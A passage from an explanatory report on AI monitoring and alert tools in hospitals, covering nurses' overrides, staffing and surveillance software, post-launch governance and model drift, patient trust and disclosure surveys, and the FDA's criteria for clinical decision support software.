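A hospital can make policy of what happened here by chance. It can let any nurse pause a treatment started because of an alert and require a doctor to come within a few minutes. It can also add a question about kidney failure to the fluid order. The Johns Hopkins sepsis tool avoids part of the problem by prompting the treating doctor to evaluate each alert.

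The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. That principle would not have settled this case, because both people arguing were nurses and the treatment that ended the argument needed a doctor. A quick way to bring in someone who could decide would have been a more useful protection.

This is Hart's account, given some years later. The hospital declined to discuss the case and said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman, and a charge nurse might have ordered them for blood pressure that low even without the software. The case shows how an alert, a protocol and a difference in rank can combine, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

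### Staffing and surveillance

Hart had time to examine his patient, but nurses on short-staffed wards may not. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), the most detailed recent study of nurses' experience with AI, treats staffing as a central concern. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They look closely at three products: Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and charting software from Epic, the company that developed the deterioration index.

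Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the study. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses. The nurses said the tools arrived quickly, often with no explanation of what would change. Wells and Park also found little independent evidence that the tools worked as advertised.

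The report's publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a critic of the AI industry and calls its health care research "independent, participatory, and action-oriented". The report opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines several real nurses' experiences. A press release from National Nurses United shows that the participants' union was already calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care in 2024, so the participants may be more critical than other nurses. Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. They also left out older scores that experts designed with fixed points, so the study cannot show whether learned tools cause nurses more trouble than those scores did. The study is useful for finding problems that an override log would miss, such as a nurse not knowing whom to tell about a mistake.

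HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, uses software called Timpani to schedule nurses at about 130 sites. Timpani affects who is on the ward to answer an alert, although it does not monitor patients. Nurses told Wells and Park that it had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure the software's performance, and that Timpani has saved nursing managers a great deal of time.

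HCA also says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions. Nurses told the magazine *Wired* that some local managers could edit the schedules at first but now have to send problem shifts to a central team in Nashville, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). These accounts could both be true, in which case a person can overrule the software, but that person is not the local manager, who would know if, for example, all the nurses on tonight's shift were new.

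Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior. She said she had delayed care for the sickest patients while she guided these colleagues. An HCA executive has written that more than 98% of schedules include a mix of skill and experience. If that figure refers to individual shifts, a unit with two shifts a day could still have an unbalanced one about every 25 days, so the two claims do not contradict each other.

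Surveys include more nurses but mostly measure opinions. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*). Advisory Board (2024) reports that in facilities where software predicted patients' outcomes or risks, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Fixed scores can be reasonable, because colleagues would no longer know what a score meant if every nurse could edit it. But nurses need somewhere to record their disagreement beside the score, where the next doctor will see it.

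Monitoring staff may discourage them from disagreeing with the tool. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a September survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. A nurse who thinks her manager counts her overrides may accept advice she doubts, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. However, tracking is not always punitive, and a hospital must log overrides to learn from them.

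Nurses who answer calls at Kaiser Permanente, the health system whose deterioration alerts were associated with fewer deaths, describe this kind of pressure. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call time affected their monthly scores. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, had stayed on the line with a suicidal patient for more than an hour until the police arrived. She had not seen anyone lose their job over long calls. Kaiser said that it does not use average call length to assess performance, and that people review the results of its monitoring tools.

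Seven interviews are too few to settle that dispute, but call length matters a great deal in remote monitoring because a phone call is often the nurse's only way to check a recommendation. A patient who is confused, frightened or hard of hearing may well need more than 15 minutes.

A rule that staff must answer every alert can take time from patients who need it more. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. By that estimate, the alerts were right far more often than those at Stanford. But hospital policy required bedside staff to assess each one, even when this took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Mitchell's complaint is as much about this rule as about the false alerts, because it leaves nurses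 little freedom to decide that another patient needs them first. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its tools and that decisions remain with care teams.

### Whether AI gives nurses more time

Hospitals and nursing leaders also describe benefits. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Mercy Health cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%, according to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*. A nurse who used to spend 12 minutes on these notes would save about ten minutes a shift.

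At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before they have a stent fitted in a heart artery. The laboratory's director told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. A Mount Sinai nurse told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. A fair estimate of the saving would subtract the time they spend checking.

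These figures come from organisations with an interest in the tools' success, and they concern paperwork and routine calls, not clinical monitoring. They are still relevant because a nurse could use the time saved to examine a patient whose score looks wrong. But if the hospital assigns her another patient instead, she may have no more time to question an alert than before.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, takes a position between the union and the hospitals. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he warns that developers are building clinical tools without nurses' input and that the tools may add to nurses' work. He also thinks software could catch sepsis earlier by detecting gradual changes, such as a heart rate rising from 87 to 125 over six hours. He wants both a nurse who understands the record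 system and a nurse who does the job in question to help redesign the work. The record specialist can explain how an alert travels through the software but needs the triage nurse to explain what work it interrupts.

### What has to continue after launch

A tool needs to be re-evaluated after it is approved, because its accuracy can change even when the software doesn't. This is called model drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in laboratory equipment, patients, coding practice and clinical care among its causes, and reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. If Ruth's hospital bought a laboratory analyser that gave slightly higher potassium readings, her heart failure software might start to withhold safe dose increases, and her nurse would see only that it was withholding increases more often.

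*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. In response, the reviewers proposed a six-point governance checklist covering design through maintenance.

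Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when software goes live is stronger than the finding supports. A hospital can have a working arrangement for oversight and not describe it in a paper, especially one about the launch. The sample of twelve studies is also very small. Even if it were random, up to about a quarter of all such studies could report formal oversight. Some hospitals do adjust their tools with staff. At Duke, the nurses who answer the tool's pages helped lengthen the interval between them. But if hospitals don't publish how they oversee a tool, others can't copy what works.

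Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses "accountability vacuum" to mean a failure to assign these responsibilities clearly or carry them out. Someone may still be legally liable after an injury, but that does not make anyone responsible for checking the tool each month. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes how responsibility can spread across departments until users' complaints no longer reach anyone with the authority to change the system.

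Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three kinds. In real-time oversight, a clinician corrects a single output, as Hart did in effect. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the software or the way staff use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A bedside nurse can supply evidence for systemic oversight but can't do it alone, because she sees only her own patients and can't change the model.

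*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each tool have a named clinical owner, a named technical owner and a way to restore an earlier version. The owners would track repeated overrides and safety events, and decide in advance what would lead them to recalibrate or suspend the tool. For Ruth's programme, a cardiologist and a software engineer might meet every month. If nurses had rejected the same suggestion 30 times, they would read those cases. They would also read a sample of accepted suggestions. They might agree to suspend all dose suggestions if the software ever proposed an increase for a patient whose potassium was above the limit.

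Baydili and colleagues recommend that hospitals also monitor missing data and results in different groups of patients. A stable average can hide worse results in one group. For example, if a tool's sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% in 90% of patients and falls from 80% to 35% in the other 10%, its overall sensitivity stays at 80%, assuming both groups deteriorate equally often.

Local testing has to resume whenever the software or the ward changes substantially. The hospital can run a new version silently beside the old one, as Duke did before introducing its new model, and compare the two on its own patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a complete working system of this kind, which combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking, and notes that published examples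 remain rare.

Someone must also have the power to switch the tool off. UC Davis Health in California stopped using BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, after trying it on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that managers had few clear answers about how quickly staff should respond. Managers had said the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that those vital signs would change late in such a stroke, and that a nurse might first notice slurred speech or a patient who was hard to wake.

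The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year. It said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors, while Beebe said nurses had been noticing the sickest patients' problems much sooner. Because the hospital had run the sensor alongside the old monitors, it could compare the two, and staff still had the monitors to rely on when the pilot ended. A tool that has replaced the old routine is harder to turn off. A hospital using one needs a written fallback, such as extra vital-sign checks, and someone on duty at night who can put it into effect.

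### When prevention makes an alert look false

An alert that helps staff prevent a complication can look like a false alarm in the records. This is a problem for anyone who retrains the model on those records.

Suppose 100 surgical patients have the same pattern of rising heart rate and falling oxygen, and 40 of them would deteriorate under the ward's usual care. A model trained on records from before its launch estimates each patient's risk at 40%. The hospital has set it to send an alert at 20% or more, so nurses receive alerts for all 100 patients and act early enough to prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating.

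The records now show ten patients who deteriorated and 90 who did not. The usual count would be 90 false alerts out of 100, but 30 of those 90 patients stayed well because staff responded. The other 60 would have stayed well anyway. If the hospital retrains the model on these records alone, the model will estimate a 10% risk for this pattern and stop sending alerts for it, so the next 100 patients will get only the usual care.

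| Version of the model | Records used for training | Estimated risk | Alert sent | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before launch | 40% | Yes | 10 of 100 |
| Retrained | While alerts were on | 10% | No | 40 of 100 |
| Retrained again | While alerts were off | 40% | Yes | 10 of 100 |

Hospitals would more often mix old records with new ones, which would only delay the problem. With equal numbers of each, the estimated risk would be 25% and the alerts would continue. Once the new records outnumbered the old by more than two to one, the estimate would fall below 20% and the alerts would stop.

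An alert can also cause the event it predicts. The Epic index predicts rapid response calls, among other events. If an alert prompts a call that nobody would otherwise have made, the prediction will count as right even if the patient was never in danger. A model retrained on those records could learn to overestimate the risk for similar patients.

Recording what staff do after each alert would help the tool's owners tell a prevented event from a false alarm, though the records will be incomplete, as they were in the Wake Forest trial. Clinicians can also review a sample of alerts that were not followed by an event, but they often won't be able to tell what would have happened without treatment.

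The most reliable method is to hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients or wards and see how many deteriorate with usual care. A hospital can do this fairly easily while it introduces a tool in stages. Hiding alerts becomes much harder to justify once staff believe they save lives, so the best time to collect this evidence is before every ward has them.

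## What patients trust

Patients have fewer ways than nurses to check a monitoring tool. Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure, uses the scale and talks to her nurse, but she doesn't see the software's alert limits or know how long anyone spends on its alerts. She relies on the tool to interpret her weight correctly, on her nurse and doctor to notice when it is wrong, and on the clinic to employ enough staff and protect her data. She may trust her doctor completely but hardly trust the software. What she says about trust may also differ from how she acts, such as whether she weighs herself every morning or takes the dose the clinic recommends.

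### Surveys about AI in general

Most large surveys cover AI in healthcare as a whole. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In that survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure. About half (53%) thought they had little or no say in the use of AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. The six tasks listed in the survey ranged from reading scans to booking appointments and did not include monitoring.

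Americans may be growing warier of AI in their care. In a January 2026 SSRS poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* is slightly more relevant to monitoring. Of about 13,500 hospital patients, 41.8% trusted AI to give accurate information about how they were responding to treatment.

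Trust in the organisation that uses the AI appears to be lower still. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) found that 65.8% of 2,039 US adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who trusted the health system in general had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, whereas knowing more about AI made no clear difference. A hospital with a poor reputation may therefore gain little by explaining its algorithm. The exact percentages may have changed since the survey was done in 2023.

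### Patients with heart disease and diabetes

Suepiantham and Katira (2025), in *Patient Perspectives Towards Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure Care*, surveyed patients much like Ruth. Their 110 respondents attended a heart failure clinic in St Helens, England, and most were over 70.

| Proposed use of AI | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor uses AI to help decide treatment | 38.1% | 30.9% |
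| AI creates the treatment plan without the doctor | 18.2% | 61.8% |
| AI adjusts treatment at home, with fewer visits to the cardiologist | 21.8% | 60.0% |
| AI creates the plan and is better than doctors at improving heart failure | 32% | 49% |

Of the patients, 97.3% said they would trust the cardiologist if the cardiologist and the AI disagreed. They were comparing a doctor they knew with software they had probably never used. Nearly all (93.6%) were already confident in their cardiologist's plan, and about a third said they did not know what AI was. The question about treatment at home also combined losing visits with having software adjust their drugs, so some patients may have objected more to losing visits.

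People with diabetes seem more willing, at least when a clinician recommends the device. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 418 people with diabetes in which 82% said they would use a wearable device with AI if their healthcare provider recommended it. That figure measures trust in the provider at least as much as trust in the device.

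Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, asked 1,939 US adults to imagine that a blood test had shown they were at risk of type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, an AI tool drafted a plan of medication and diet changes, which the doctor reviewed and updated. In the other, a chatbot read data from the patient's glucose monitor, gave advice on diet and exercise, and could suggest contacting the doctor. About 47% said it was fairly or very true that they were comfortable with the doctor's tool, compared with 39% for the chatbot.

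The average difference was only 0.21 points on a four-point scale. It doesn't isolate the value of review, because the doctor's tool also recommended medication, which is riskier than diet advice, and the chatbot had access to more intimate data.

Interviews suggest that people's willingness to rely on AI depends on the stakes. In *Between Hope and Skepticism*, parents of chronically ill children accepted AI for reminders and symptom alerts but wanted a doctor to make serious decisions. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, people with Parkinson's disease said human review provides reassurance and accountability, though one expected to trust AI more as it became more accurate.

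### The effect of having a clinician present

Experiments can measure how much people value a clinician when they have to give something up to have one. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, showed 3,000 US adults six pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The visits varied at random in six features, and respondents chose the visit they preferred from each pair. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that respondents would choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

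| Feature | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
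| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Including a clinician had a substantial effect of 18.4 points, which implies that when only one visit in a pair included a clinician, respondents chose that visit about 68% of the time. Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on the comparison with an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, and few hospitals would knowingly buy one. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added 13.4 points, less than adding a clinician did.

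The experiment also measured how respondents reacted to a clinician's presence, not to the quality of the review. Respondents did not learn whether the clinician would examine the rash, check the AI's diagnosis or simply read it out. Some may have wanted someone to talk to.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the review itself. Participants in Germany imagined four eye appointments and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust was 5.28 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

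The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. If the doctor looked at it together with the images, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting alone. If the doctor formed an opinion first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less consistently. A suggested diagnosis made no clear difference in the first experiment but lowered willingness by about half a point in the second when the doctor saw everything together. The participants were about 25 on average, so these results may not apply to people like Ruth, who depend on the same doctor for years.

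Patients reasonably prefer a doctor who makes a judgment before consulting the AI, but that order does not guarantee better decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it did not improve physicians' final scores.

### Telling patients that their doctor used AI

Disclosing AI use lowers trust in the doctor in most experiments, but the size of the effect varies. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Average trust was 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less empathetic.

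Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, reported a much larger effect among 1,762 US adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' intention to seek help from a doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor made moderate use of "AI, such as ChatGPT", and 0.30 when the use was extensive. It averaged 0.63 when the description said the doctor did not use AI.

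The two studies' results differ partly because of the comparison group. Chen and Cui's main estimate combines people who read nothing about AI with people who read that the doctor avoided it, which widens the gap. Compared with only the first group, the fall was 0.16 to 0.20. On the same scale, willingness to make an appointment fell by 0.07 to 0.12 in the experiment by Reis and colleagues. Chen and Cui's participants also knew almost nothing else about the doctor and were not told whether the doctor checked ChatGPT's answers.

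Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested how disclosing the author of a reply affected readers' satisfaction with it. Their 1,455 respondents, nearly all current or former patients of Duke's hospitals, read replies to hypothetical messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They preferred the replies written by AI by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI as the author than when it named the doctor, regardless of who had written the reply. Still, 78% were satisfied when the label named AI, compared with 82% when it named the doctor.

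Satisfaction was about the same with no label as with a label naming the doctor, which suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. Cavalier and colleagues also asked people which of five disclosures they preferred. The most popular was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". People are comfortable with this wording partly because it is vague. If software drafted the whole reply and the doctor just pressed "send", the wording would mislead patients about who did the work.

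All of these experiments used hypothetical care scenarios. They show that honesty about AI may have a small downside for hospitals, but not whether a patient who learns that AI sorts her readings would stop sending them.

### What adherence can and cannot measure

Wearing a sensor or answering daily questions looks like a more practical test of trust than a survey. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery* (Bis, Gościńska-Bis and colleagues, 2026) followed 76 patients from a heart surgery centre in Katowice, Poland, for 30 days at home. All but one completed the programme, and patients took 82% of scheduled blood pressure, pulse and weight measurements. They rated the programme 6.3 out of 7 on an anonymous questionnaire.

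Yet the programme asked each patient for 15 wound photographs, and half of the 71 patients who sent any provided seven or fewer usable ones. Patients can approve of monitoring and still skip part of it, perhaps because the wound has healed. The high rating also came from a selected group, since patients who did not feel able to use the equipment could not join. Participants also had a lot of human contact. Software screened their heart recordings, but clinicians reviewed the measurements every day and held 494 remote consultations, more than six per patient.

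Adherence varies widely between programmes. In *Patient-Centered mHealth Intervention to Improve Self-Care in Patients With Chronic Heart Failure*, patients weighed themselves on about 86% of days over eight weeks. In *A Digital Home-Based Health Care Center for Remote Monitoring of Side Effects*, which followed people having breast cancer treatment, adherence fell from 63% at two weeks to 37% at four. The usual reasons for missing a task were faulty devices, trouble handling them and lack of time. None of these is distrust of the software or the doctor, although a device that keeps failing could cause distrust.

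Missing data can also be a sign of illness. *Clinical Outcomes on Remote Monitoring Compliance in Patients With Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* reports that 6.9% of patients who sent at least two scheduled transmissions a year died, compared with 15.4% of those who sent fewer. Monitoring may have helped the first group, but sicker patients may also have been less able to send data. If a clinic assumes that patients who don't send data are refusing to, it could lose touch with the people who most need a call.

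Patients who use a tool do not necessarily trust it. Shao and colleagues attribute the growing use of automated insulin pumps mainly to better glucose control and accumulating evidence, and warn against reading it as a direct measure of trust. People may also follow advice they doubt because they cannot afford an alternative. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults, 27% of those who had recently used AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026).

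A better test would randomly vary what real patients learn about how their readings are reviewed, then measure whether they keep sending data and follow the resulting advice. None of the disclosure and oversight experiments above did this.

### Differences between patients

In the St Helens clinic, age, sex and education had no clear association with patients' views on AI. Chen and Cui likewise found that disclosure lowered trust by similar amounts across age groups, education levels and political parties. But St Helens patients who owned a smartphone had 2.6 times the odds of being more accepting of AI adjustments at home, compared with the roughly three in ten who did not own one.

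Patients' past experiences with the health system appear to matter more. Nong and Platt found that people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 34% lower odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly, and 43% lower odds of trusting it to protect them from harm by an AI tool. This held after adjustment for their general trust in the system.

A doctor's involvement doesn't reassure everyone equally. In the diabetes survey, Black respondents' odds of being comfortable with the doctor's AI tool were about half those of White respondents, but there was no clear difference for the chatbot. This may be because review by a doctor is less comforting to people doctors have treated badly, though Carmona Clavijo and colleagues did not test this. Race alone doesn't predict attitudes reliably. After similar adjustments, Nong and Platt found that Black respondents were somewhat more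 likely than White respondents to trust their health system to prevent harm from AI.

Some groups also have more reason for caution because the tool may work less well for them. Tanner, Rochon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 heart surgery patients and ten staff at two English hospitals for *Exploring patient and NHS staff acceptability of artificial intelligence-supported surgical wound monitoring*. A few staff doubted that the software could assess wounds on darker skin, where redness is harder to see. None of the patients interviewed was Black, so the study's generally favourable findings provide little evidence about the people most affected.

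### Privacy and human contact

Home monitoring can reveal when someone sleeps, eats or has visitors. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* reviewed 70 interview-based studies of older people. Confidentiality came up in 24 of them, always as a harm, and control and surveillance came up in 19. Recording images and sound was a particular worry. A chest patch that sends only heart rate and temperature should therefore be easier to accept than a camera in the bedroom.

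The benefit also depends on a person's situation. One participant in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* thought a personal monitor was a great idea for someone alone at home and at risk of falling or passing out. Another complained that telephone help was all automated and wanted to speak with a person.

Patients' concern about where their data go is well founded. Shao and colleagues describe a class action lawsuit against the maker of a connected insulin pen, whose companion app used tracking tools that disclosed users' health and personal information. A nurse who checks every dose can't prevent such disclosures. Shaw and colleagues found that research on wearable monitors in hospital wards had not explicitly examined privacy. They did find that monitoring seldom distressed patients when they could see staff overseeing it, but that false alerts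 or a lack of response sometimes weakened patients' confidence.

### When reassurance is misplaced

In the English wound study, patients sent photographs once a week after leaving hospital. Software moved worrying pictures to the top of the list, and staff were supposed to review and answer every submission, although one of the patients interviewed received no replies. Patients found the monitoring reassuring, and one said it felt like having an extra eye on him. But another, surprised by how quickly the reply came, said he "couldn't tell whether a human being had looked at the photos". The reply did not make clear that staff were meant to review them.

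The Polish researchers Bis and colleagues tested their experimental wound software on stored photographs, not in patient care, but its errors show what could go wrong. Surgeons had judged 15 of the 147 test pictures inflamed. The software flagged 11 of these and four others. The 132 pictures it left unflagged included four that the surgeons had judged inflamed.

Suppose Martin's hospital used software with the same results, and a nurse signed a "healing well" message for each unflagged picture without opening it. She would be right 97% of the time, and patients would be pleased with the fast replies, but she would also sign that message for four pictures of inflamed wounds. If she opened every picture and spotted half of the inflamed wounds the software had missed, she would sign it for only two. The other patients would receive the same messages either way, so their satisfaction could not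 show which arrangement was safer.

False reassurance could even leave Martin worse off than no monitoring. Without the message, he might have rung the surgical team about the redness.

Patients' wish for a doctor in charge doesn't show that review makes care safer. Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians are limited in how well they can oversee AI, and that suitably trained ones are scarce. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A clinician can still help in ways that have little to do with catching software errors, as Ruth's nurse did when she learned about the missing tablets. Patients may also reasonably want someone to be accountable to them, even if review doesn't improve accuracy. Those are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but a hospital that promises safety needs evidence from outcomes or from decisions that have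 been checked.

### What patients would have to be told

Ruth's trust is warranted only if the tool and its oversight work and she has information that would let her notice if they didn't. Patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* asked for much of this information. They wanted to know who oversees a tool, whether their own care team reviews its output, and whether anyone might share or sell their data.

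Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's argument that simply telling patients that AI is in use means little to them, while technical details may overwhelm them. Facts that affect what a patient does are more useful. The table gives invented examples for Ruth's programme.

| Vague reassurance | Information Ruth could use |
|---|---|
| "Your care team monitors your readings." | A nurse reads alerts on weekdays from nine to five. A reading sent on Friday night may wait until Monday. |
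| "The system will spot problems." | It misses about one serious problem in five. If you are breathless, call us or an ambulance even if your readings look normal. |
| "A doctor reviews every recommendation." | Your doctor sees your recent readings and blood tests before approving a new dose, but does not know about missed tablets unless you tell us. |
| "Your data are secure." | The clinic and the software company can see your readings. The company may not sell them. |

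The Katowice programme gave patients some of this information. They knew it did not provide emergency care and that they should call an ambulance if they needed it. Tanner and colleagues recommend that a clinician sign each reply about a wound. A signature would answer the patient's question only if it meant the clinician had looked at the picture. A clearer message would state who looked at the picture and when, or that only software had checked it.

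Informed consent requires a choice as well as information. If Ruth can refuse AI monitoring only by giving up home monitoring altogether, her agreement is little evidence that she trusts the software. A clinic could offer her scheduled phone calls instead, though these would take more staff time. It should also ask for her consent again if the software's role changes. In the St Helens survey, 38.1% of patients were happy for a doctor to use AI in deciding treatment, but only 21.8% were happy for AI to adjust it at home with fewer visits, so a clinic cannot treat consent to the first as consent to the second.

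## What the law requires of human review

Under American device law, whether software needs federal oversight depends partly on whether a clinician could check its advice. The test is not whether a clinician actually does so before the advice changes the care of a patient like Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure. The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but this duty will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

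### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs it may not use | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body |
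| 2. Inputs it may use | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Support or advise a health care professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
| 4. Independent review | Enable that professional to review the basis for the advice, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it |

A company can sell software that meets all four criteria without showing the FDA that it works. Software that fails any of them is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval, depending on the risk. Neither classification requires a clinician to review anything. Making review possible can help exempt software from regulation, but software that doesn't allow review can still reach the market if the FDA accepts the evidence for it.

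The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance does not bind companies or courts. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected one on 29 January. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the corrected text in its *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

### Urgent decisions

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed Criterion 3. Critics objected that the law's wording on recommendations does not mention time, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). On 6 January 2026, the FDA moved its treatment of time-critical decisions to Criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency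 makes automation bias worse.

This is a better legal argument, because a lack of time does prevent independent review. But Covington concludes that the overall approach has not changed, since software for urgent decisions still counts as a device.

The edit was also incomplete. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 6 January text still linked urgent decisions to Criterion 3 in at least one place. The FDA removed a leftover reference in the 29 January version and called this a minor correction. The examples at the end still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", but this makes no practical difference because failing one criterion is enough. The FDA has never defined "time-critical", which is a more serious gap.

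The January guidance changed how the FDA treats single recommendations. In 2022, the FDA held that software giving one answer instead of a list of options failed Criterion 3, as did most risk scores. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails Criterion 3, so the FDA could withdraw its leniency. The guidance does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

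### Four monitoring tools under the guidance

| Tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ward deterioration alert | Device | It supports an urgent decision |
| Prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device | The FDA gives this as an example |
| Blood pressure treatment prompt for a doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review its basis | It matches the patient's details to guidelines |
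| App that tells the patient what to do | Device | The advice does not go to a professional |

**Ward alerts.** The FDA gives the example of software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a clinician to signs of deterioration. It fails Criterion 1 because hourly readings form a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate encounters generally do not, so an early warning score that nurses calculate on their rounds might pass that criterion. If the score then triggered an urgent call for a nurse to see Martin, the invented surgical patient, it would still fail Criterion 4. The method of prediction makes no difference here, so the three-sign rule in the SCREEN trial would face the same test as a learned model.

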